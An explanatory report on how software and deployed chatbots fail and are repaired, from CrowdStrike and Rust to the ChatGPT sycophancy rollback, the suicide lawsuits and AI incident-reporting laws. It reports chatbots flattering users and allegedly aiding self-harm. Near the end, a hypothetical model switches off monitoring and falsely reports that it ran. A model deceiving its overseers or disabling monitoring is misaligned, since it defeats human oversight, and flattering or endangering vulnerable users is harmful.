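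A bulletin count also leaves out flaws that nobody has found. Lipner and Howard, who both worked at Microsoft, wrote that it was "premature" to make conclusive claims. Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* reports that Lipner later pointed to tests by Dan Kaminsky, an outside researcher who fed programs malformed data and found significantly fewer vulnerabilities in newer versions. Such tests are better evidence than bulletin counts because a tester can put the same effort into each version of a program.

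The drop for Windows is large enough that the program probably helped, but nobody can say which part of it did. Microsoft's security team thought threat modeling mattered most, but that would be hard to check because the flaws it prevents never appear in any count. Some of the gain may also have come from switching features off. The web server in Windows Server 2003 needed one security bulletin in its first two years, for a component that Microsoft no longer installed by default.

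### How a language can remove a class of fault

When a program stores a message, it reserves a block of memory of a certain size. In C and C++, which programmers have long used for operating systems, a program can write past the end of the block or keep using the block after releasing it. An attacker who sends an overlong message may be able to overwrite neighboring memory and take control of the device.

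A patch for such a flaw might add a length check at one place in the code, but Android contains millions of lines, and a developer could forget the same check anywhere else. Rust, a newer language, makes the checks automatic. Its compiler, the tool that turns code into a working program, rejects code that could use a block of memory after giving it up. The finished program also checks each attempt to read or write a list and stops if the position is out of range. A developer who makes the old mistake gets an error message or a crash instead of a security hole. Much like an interlock on a machine, these checks guard against mistakes that nobody has found yet.

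Google introduced Rust for new Android code and left most of the old code alone. Privacy Guides' *Less Than 20% of New Vulnerabilities in Android are Memory Safety Related* (2025) explains that old code tends to have far fewer vulnerabilities than new code, so rewriting it would achieve less. Old code has fewer partly because developers have had years to find and patch its flaws.

Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 35% in 2022, 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to under 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), so their share did not fall only because other flaws became more common.

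*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and that it was found before release. Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million lines. One flaw is a tiny sample, but even allowing for chance, the true rate for Rust is probably below one per million lines, or about a thousandth of the older rate. The comparison favors Rust somewhat, because the code is newer and people have had less time to find its flaws.

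That one flaw was in code that developers had marked "unsafe", which lifts some of Rust's checks so that a program can work directly with hardware or older code. About 4% of Android's Rust code is marked this way. A second safeguard, which leaves protected gaps between blocks of memory, would have stopped an attacker from exploiting the flaw. Google treated the case as a near miss, and its postmortem found that the company's crash reports had not made the cause clear.

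Rust also seems to save work. Google's engineers spent 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes, and they rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Many of the engineers write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, although they may choose Rust for easier projects. If the result holds, Google did not have to develop software more slowly to make it safer.

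Leveson blames most software accidents on programs that correctly carry out a bad design, which Rust does not prevent. Companies can remove a class of fault with tools like Rust only if a computer can recognize that fault by rule.

### The update that stopped 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells software that watches computers for signs of attack. The software runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a crash takes down the whole computer. On July 19, 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed the Windows computers that received it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of the affected devices belonged to organizations that run critical services.

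CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in how the software compared activity on the computer with patterns in the update. One file specified 21 pieces of information for each comparison, but the software supplied only 20. This did no harm for months, because every earlier pattern accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software never read it. CrowdStrike's tests used the same kind of pattern. The July update was the first to require a particular value there. When the software tried to read the 21st item, it read past the end of the list and crashed.

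The CrowdStrike failure was a memory error of the kind that Rust checks for. But Rust normally responds to an invalid list position by stopping the program, and stopping a program in the kernel can crash the computer. Even in Rust, CrowdStrike would have had to write code to handle the error safely.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages. It tried them on its own computers first, then on volunteers, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company sent these pattern updates to everyone at once because they were meant to counter new attacks quickly. The company classed them as configuration data rather than code, but they could still crash computers.

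CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that did not fix computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many by hand. It took until July 29 for about 99% of the usual number of computers to be back online. Fortune 500 companies alone lost more than $5 billion, according to Geller, a reporter for Cybersecurity Dive.

A staged rollout would have worked very well for CrowdStrike's faulty update. If the company had begun with 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed, and it would have noticed almost at once. A small first group can easily miss a much rarer fault, such as one that harms one user in 10 million.

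CrowdStrike fixed the mismatch and added the missing checks. It now releases pattern updates in stages and lets customers decide when to take them. Microsoft went further and requires the security companies in its partner program to release updates gradually and monitor the results (*The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025). It is also working with them to move their products out of the kernel, so that a similar error would crash only the security program. That would protect Windows against faults nobody has found, but the move is slow. About 100 companies belong to the program, and CIO Dive reports that only a dozen or so are working closely with Microsoft on the change.

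### When AI finds flaws faster than people can patch them

Staged rollout takes time, which defenders may not have. By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, recounts that a 2024 audit found a flaw in PHP, but the volunteers and staff who maintain it could not agree on a fix. Every option risked breaking websites or slowing them down, and nobody knew of a way to use the flaw to take over a server. Work on a fix stopped and restarted for months.

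In 2026, reviewers using AI tools found that flaw and a related one, and showed how dangerous they were. The PHP Foundation made the fix its top priority in August and planned a coordinated release for October. Rumors spread online, and a security company mistakenly published a video of a working attack. Another company released the patch to its customers early, so attackers could study it before everyone else had it. The foundation published the fix on October 21, a day ahead of schedule. Governments and companies took hundreds of websites offline that day rather than leave them exposed. The security firm Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

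Installing the patch may also have caused an outage. On November 17, the US National Security Agency lost an internal network that it uses for classified information. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up". *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the agency said only that the outage happened during "scheduled routine maintenance". Both accounts could be true, since patching is maintenance, but Clayton's is one official's explanation, not the finding of a published investigation.

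Installing updates gradually would not have prevented every outage that month. Microsoft's email and office services failed worldwide on November 11, and the company traced the failure partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had started installing in the summer.

AI could still help defenders more than attackers. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) sets out the arguments on both sides. AI can find flaws before attackers do, which lets developers fix them before they are exploited. But attackers also learn from each disclosure about a flaw that many users will be slow to patch. Google has reported that attackers already use AI to work out from a patch which flaw it fixes. Code that never contained the flaw needs no patch, so prevention becomes more valuable as flaws are found faster.

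### Who pays when software fails

Developers have had little legal reason to invest in prevention. Software licenses typically provide a program "as is", with no promise that it will work, and limit what a customer can recover to roughly the price paid. Courts do not enforce all of these terms, but customers still bear most of the losses.

The European Union has passed two laws that shift some of this cost. Its Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. If the case is too technical for the person to prove, a court can presume the defect or the link to the harm. A developer can be liable for a harmful update or for failing to supply a security update that the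 product needed, and no contract can remove liability under the directive.

The directive lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data. It also covers medically recognized psychological harm, which is at issue in some American lawsuits over chatbots. It does not cover a company's lost business, so it would not have helped the firms that lost billions in the CrowdStrike outage. Free, open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into its own product can be liable for the result.

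Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to tell European authorities when they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents. From December 11, 2027, manufacturers will also have to design their products securely, sell them without known exploitable flaws, and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. The Act does not cover medical devices, cars or certified aviation equipment, which have their own rules.

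*Certifying Ghosts* argues that the Act assumes manufacturers can issue updates faster than attackers can exploit flaws, which is often untrue. This is a fair criticism of the update rules, but it applies less to the secure design requirement, which could reduce the number of flaws that need a patch.

Nobody can measure the effect of either law yet, because in early December 2026 the reporting duties are less than three months old and the directive does not yet apply to any product. The first numbers will also be hard to interpret, because reports of exploited flaws will probably rise as companies learn to file them, whether or not software is getting safer. Reports about medical devices rose in the same way in the 1990s.

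## How are harmful failures of deployed chatbots repaired?

Companies repair chatbots by changing their instructions, filtering their replies, training them further or restoring an earlier version. They can send a repair to every user at once, but they cannot show that the failure is gone. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, days after releasing it. Most of the protections it added for people in crisis came after a teenager's parents sued the company over his death. OpenAI's own tests suggest that its newer models respond better, but outside testers found serious gaps in its safeguards for teenagers.

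### Four ways to patch a language model

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using billions of numbers set during training. No single line of code makes it flatter a user or mishandle a message from someone in despair, so engineers can't fix these failures by correcting one. They have four other options.

| Patch | What it changes | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
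| New instruction | The system prompt, a text the model receives before each conversation | The model may not follow it |
| Filter | A separate program, called a classifier, blocks messages or replies it rates as dangerous | It misses some and blocks some harmless ones |
| Further training | The numbers inside the model | Other behavior may change too |
| Rollback | The whole model | The old model's faults return |

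When AECL fixed the Therac-25's counter, anyone who read the new code could see that it would never reach zero again. Nobody can check a retrained model by reading it, so developers have to test it on sample conversations. To be 95% confident that fewer than one sensitive conversation in 100,000 goes wrong, they would need about 300,000 test conversations without a failure. Somebody would have to grade each one correctly, and the tests would have to resemble what real users write.

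Further training can also affect behavior that developers didn't intend to change, because the model uses the same parameters for every reply. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, developers score them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A signal that rewards warmth in small talk may also make the model respond more warmly when a user describes a bad medical decision.

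### The update that flattered everyone

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 24, 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account published on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

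Two changes that are harmless separately can do this together. In a made-up example, a frank reply scores 8 for quality and 5 for popularity, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If only quality counts, the frank reply wins. If one change shifts 20% of the weight to popularity, the frank reply still wins, by 7.4 to 6.6. The same is true if a second change of the same size is made instead. With both changes, popularity has 40% of the weight and the flattering reply wins, by 7.2 to 6.8.

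The update passed OpenAI's tests. It generally did well on automated evaluations of skills and behavior, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on topics such as suicide. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update despite their concerns because of the positive signals from users.

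The A/B test was a staged rollout, but it was unlikely to catch this fault. OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings as part of both the model's training and its evaluation, so a model that had learned to please people too much would do well on that measure. In Google's address book, by contrast, a missing picture counted as an error whether or not the user minded.

The release reached all users by Friday, April 25. OpenAI watched the results over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, a quick recovery by most standards. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a short failure could reach many of them.

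OpenAI then changed its release rules:

- Problems with personality, deception, reliability or made-up facts can now block a launch, even when the A/B test looks good.
- Sycophancy tests became part of the release process.
- Expert testers' impressions count for more.
- Some updates go first to volunteers.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and lists their known limitations.

The software developer Simon Willison found the first account thin, but Willison (2025) compared the second to a good outage postmortem. The comparison is fair, because OpenAI described a bad decision and changed the process that had allowed it. OpenAI also acknowledged that its release process did not yet include its research on emotional reliance, in which users become unhealthily attached to the chatbot. It did not announce that it was adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests until October, two months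 after the first lawsuit over a suicide.

A rollback also depends on the old version being safe. Adam Raine, whose parents brought that lawsuit, died two weeks before the April update, after months of using earlier versions of ChatGPT.

### The Raine lawsuit

Raine was a 16-year-old in California who began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI on August 26. Their lawyers at Edelson PC allege in the *First Amended Complaint* that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his family see the warning signs. According to the lawsuit, as reported by Fortune (2025), OpenAI's systems had identified 377 messages in his chats as self-harm content.

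If that number is right, OpenAI detected the danger but had no adequate response. Its policy at the time was to send conversations to human reviewers when a user seemed to be planning to harm someone else. The company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy.

The parents also allege that OpenAI had loosened its rules on self-harm. They say ChatGPT originally refused to discuss the subject, but in May 2024 OpenAI told the model to give users space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. Raine's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April. The timing fits the parents' account, but he might also have used ChatGPT more because his condition was getting worse.

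OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. It argued in its court filing that he had shown risk factors for several years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT and said its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that his parents quoted selected parts of chats that needed more context.

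Both sides' descriptions of the chats could be largely accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still give a dangerous answer later. The argument about terms of use is weaker, because a company that trains its model to respond to suicidal users plainly expects to have some. It is harder to determine whether ChatGPT caused the death, and the chat logs alone may not be enough to settle it.

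### Why long conversations are harder to make safe

On the day the parents sued, OpenAI described this kind of failure in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly recommend a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then break its own rules many messages later. OpenAI also acknowledged that its filters had sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because the filters had rated the content as less serious than it was.

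Long use would be dangerous even if the safeguards never weakened. If one reply in 10,000 to a vulnerable person were harmful, someone who received 10 replies would have a 0.1% chance of seeing a harmful one, while someone who received 300 a day for a month would have a 59% chance. A company that tests mainly short conversations would miss both the weakening of the safeguards and the risk that builds up over many replies.

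Some of the other lawsuits concern delusions. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports an allegation that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. A filter for talk of suicide or violence could miss such a conversation, because each message may seem harmless to anyone who doesn't know the belief is false.

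### What "1.2 million people a week" means

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people. According to the Australian Psychological Society, which did the same calculation, 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups may overlap.

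These figures are rough. OpenAI warns that when a condition is rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 800,000 users were at risk and a detector caught 90% of them, or 720,000. If it also wrongly flagged 0.06% of everyone else, or about 480,000 people, the total would again be 1.2 million, but 40% would be false alarms.

More importantly, the figure counts people who show signs of distress, not people ChatGPT has harmed. Many would have been in distress anyway, and some may have found the conversation helpful. If ChatGPT made matters worse for one in 1,000 of them and helped one in 100, it would harm 1,200 people a week and help 12,000. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of either rate. The figure does show how many people could be affected if the model handles these conversations badly, so even a small change in its behavior matters.

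### Which safeguards came first?

OpenAI had some safeguards before any lawsuit. It says it has trained its models since early 2023 to respond with empathy and not to give instructions for self-harm. Most of the later changes followed public harm or legal pressure.

| Date | Safeguard | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI lets behavior problems block a launch | The sycophantic update |
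| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5, which it says gives over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o | Raine's death, but not the lawsuit |
| September 2025 | OpenAI routes some distressed users to a more careful model and adds parental controls | The Raine lawsuit |
| October 2025 | OpenAI retrains GPT-5 and expands its safety tests | The Raine lawsuit |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for minors | A family's lawsuit 13 months earlier |
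| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages to protect minors | Several more lawsuits |
| February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | About a dozen lawsuits |
| May 2026 | OpenAI gives ChatGPT notes on warning signs in earlier chats | A court order coordinating 12 of the lawsuits |
| August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Florida's lawsuit |

The speed of OpenAI's response suggests that pressure from the lawsuits mattered. A week after the Raines sued, it published a plan for the next 120 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Parental controls arrived in September, almost three years after ChatGPT's release. But the order of events does not prove that the lawsuits caused the changes. GPT-5 came out almost three weeks before the Raines sued, and OpenAI must have started work on some of the September features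 before the lawsuit.

Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, went further than a patch and decided to bar people under 18 from open-ended chats. A Florida mother had sued the company in October 2024 over her 14-year-old son's suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that free-speech law protected the chatbot's output. Character.AI announced the ban in October 2025, to take effect by November 25, with a two-hour daily limit in the meantime. Removing the function avoids having to prove that a repaired version is safe. But it protects only the minors whom the company can identify, and some of them may move to another chatbot.

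OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users were attached to the older model and protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI could have replaced every copy at once, but it kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February 13, 2026 because customers wanted it, even though OpenAI considered newer models safer. For part of those six months, it sent sensitive conversations to newer models, which would have reduced the danger if its software recognized them as sensitive.

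### Turning the chatbot off

The Raines asked the court to require more than OpenAI has done. According to ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide*, they wanted age verification, parental controls, a feature that ends conversations about suicide or self-harm, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. OpenAI has introduced parental controls and estimates users' ages instead of verifying them. Its safety announcements of October 2025 and of February and May 2026 don't mention the feature that ends conversations or the independent audits.

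A feature that ends the conversation would resemble the interlock that hospital physicists wanted on the Therac-25, since it would work whatever the model wrote. But stopping a radiation beam only delays the patient's treatment, while cutting off someone in crisis may leave that person alone at the worst moment. A better interlock might stop the model from answering freely and connect the user to a trained person. In August 2025 OpenAI was exploring ways to connect users with therapists through ChatGPT, but said this would take time.

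Independent audits have no such drawback, and they would help with the next problem, which is finding out whether the safeguards work.

### Do the repairs work?

OpenAI's October 2025 tests are the most detailed evidence that retraining can reduce a chatbot's harmful failures. OpenAI gave its models more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The retrained GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the August version. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated that failures in real conversations on these subjects had fallen by 65%.

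If that estimate is right, the improvement has outweighed the growth in ChatGPT's use. Weekly users grew by about a quarter, from 800 million to more than a billion by September 2026. If the share of users in distress stayed the same, total failures would still be about 56% lower.

But OpenAI defined the desired behavior, chose the conversations and published the results. Its clinicians agreed on only 71–77% of ratings. The tests also measured the model's responses without tracking what happened to the people who read them. The results are good evidence that the model changed in the intended direction, but much weaker evidence of how many people the change protected.

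In May 2026, OpenAI described a further repair for long conversations. ChatGPT now keeps short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs for a limited time, so that it can respond more carefully to a request that looks harmless by itself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, but a rate can rise by 50% only if it starts at two-thirds or lower, so the old system must have failed at least a third of these tests. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a different set of long conversations. Both results may be correct, since OpenAI designed the new tests to be challenging, but they show how much a safety score depends on the choice of test conversations.

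Outside testers have had a chance to check the safeguards for teenagers. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI began placing users in a restricted version if they gave their age as 13 to 17 or its software estimated that they were under 18, as OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains. Researchers at Common Sense Media, a group that rates media for families, had already tested ChatGPT that summer, and they repeated the same prompts after the launch. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* gives the results of more than 4,000 prompts:

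- ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, as OpenAI had promised.
- It failed to refer the user to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it.
- Parents received no alerts from more than a dozen new accounts on which testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating.
- Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when testers wrote that they were 13.
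- Some behavior was worse than before the launch.

OpenAI objected that the testers had not waited the several hours it takes to activate the link between a parent's account and a teenager's. Tom Siegel, who led the tests, replied that several accounts had been linked for longer and still sent no alerts, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's objection may explain some of the missing alerts, but not the missed referrals. Siegel also acknowledged that ChatGPT's answers in a crisis had generally become shorter and better. The institute takes money from the AI industry, including companies whose products it rates, but says these funders have no control over its findings.

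Alerts did arrive for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The testers suspect that the software responds to a pattern over time rather than to a single alarming message. Waiting for a pattern would reduce false alarms, which could frighten parents and discourage teenagers from seeking help. It would also delay the warning, much as Uber's software delayed braking while it checked that a hazard was real. The delay is most dangerous when a teenager's first message about suicide is also the most urgent.

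### The lawsuits in late 2026

In February 2026, a California court brought 12 cases against OpenAI into one proceeding, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By July there were about two dozen, and lawyers for the families told the judge to expect 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last for years. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a case over the Soelberg and Adams deaths. That ruling concerned overlap with the state cases and did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame.

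Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate but coordinated lawsuits on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. They want court-ordered changes to ChatGPT as well as penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

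The states may have an easier task than the families because they can concentrate on whether OpenAI's promises were true, while a family has to show that ChatGPT contributed to a particular death. OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the states' complaints may predate the teen version. That would not excuse earlier harm, but it could affect which changes a court orders.

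In early December 2026, the families suing OpenAI over deaths were still in court in San Francisco, trying to establish whether the law can hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. They include the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, whose case joined the others in October.

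## What must AI developers report, and who can stop a deployment?

Developers of the most capable AI models must report certain serious incidents to authorities in California, the European Union and, from January 1, 2027, New York. The EU can require a company to withdraw a model from the market, but neither state law gives officials that power. None of the three requires government approval before a model's release, unlike the FDA, which requires it for many medical devices. None gives people at AI companies a neutral place to report near misses, like the one NASA runs for pilots.

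### California's definition of an incident

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) became law in September 2025 and took effect the following January. It covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training, without permission, and this results in death or injury.
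- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behavior.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

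The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries give the state some information about models that the public cannot yet use.

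The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these large developers. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but they don't face this penalty. A large developer can also be fined for breaking its own published safety framework, so if the framework promises to stop training a model that passes some danger threshold, that promise is enforceable. But the company can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

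The definition almost certainly leaves out the deaths at issue in the ChatGPT lawsuits. Even if a court found that a chatbot had contributed to a suicide, the death would not normally involve stolen weights, a loss of control or a risk to more than 50 people at once. The law also does not cover dangerous models trained with less computing power than the threshold, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to change the definition.

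### New York's shorter deadline

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts California's definition of an incident but allows only 72 hours to report one. The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so delaying a formal conclusion does not extend the deadline. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

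The act also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in New York unless they have filed a disclosure statement. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and does not have to show that the model is safe. A developer that fails to file it faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so New York's rules may become stricter without a new law.

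California and New York both considered outside audits and dropped them. The California State Assembly's *SB 53* describes an earlier draft of California's bill that would have required annual audits from 2030. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York also left out whistleblower protections. California kept them for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and a large developer must give them an internal channel for anonymous reports.

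Congress could still override both laws. National Law Review reports that President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation in December 2025, days before New York's governor signed the original act, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Both states also let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's own, if the state has judged the federal rule at least as strict.

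It is too early to say how well reporting works. Starting in January 2027, California will publish anonymized summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, and New York will follow a year later. Companies' individual reports are exempt from public-records requests, so as of early December 2026 the public has no official count of incidents.

### What Europe requires

Since August 2, 2025, *Article 55* of the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay". According to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

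The definition of a serious incident quoted by DLA Piper (2025) is much broader than California's. It includes a single death or case of serious harm to a person's health, even if the AI system led to it only indirectly. If a European user died by suicide and the developer had good reason to suspect its chatbot had contributed, the developer would probably have to report the death.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets deadlines for general-purpose AI, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

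| What the model contributed to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The developer then updates the report at least every four weeks and sends a final report with an analysis of the causes within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code is voluntary, but most of the relevant developers have signed it. Developers that haven't signed must still follow the AI Act, which sets no deadline in days for these models.

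The code also requires a Model Report, much like a safety case, in which the developer explains why a model's risks are acceptable. If the developer deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines that explanation, it must reassess the risks before releasing the change. Like the FDA's rules on changes to medical devices, this requirement accounts for the possibility that a patch may create new dangers.

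Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its separate rules for AI systems in high-risk uses until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The EU did not delay the duties on general-purpose models.

### How Europe can stop a model

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Under *Article 93*, it can request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it under *Article 101* up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a single violation.

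The Commission's AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if a company offers to fix a problem during formal talks, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. This is a reasonable way to improve a company's testing, but it would be a poor way to deal with a model that was already injuring people, and the office has not yet shown how quickly it would move from talks to a recall.

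The AI Office may also have too few staff. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wrote in 2025 that its safety unit should grow to 100 people. They expected the chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 developers, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

### A dangerous test that harms no one

Suppose a large developer is testing a new model that exceeds both computing thresholds. Engineers ask it to make a program run faster. The model finds that monitoring software is slowing the program down, switches the monitoring off, and writes in its summary that the monitoring ran throughout. An engineer discovers this the next morning, and nobody has been harmed.

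In California, only the definition's clause on deception could apply to this behavior. The engineers had set an ordinary programming task, so the exception for tests designed to bring out deception does not cover the behavior. The company must then decide whether the behavior shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If it does, the company must report it within 15 days. If the company decides otherwise, it need not file an incident report, and the state may never learn that the company had to make that decision.

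If the engineers had instead designed the test to see whether the model would switch off its monitoring, and it did, the company would not have to report an incident. This exception is reasonable because without it, the companies that tested their models hardest would have to file the most reports, which would discourage testing. But it also excludes some of the clearest early warnings. The state might still see a brief account in one of the company's summaries of risk from internal use.

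New York's law will work the same way from January, with 72 hours instead of 15 days.

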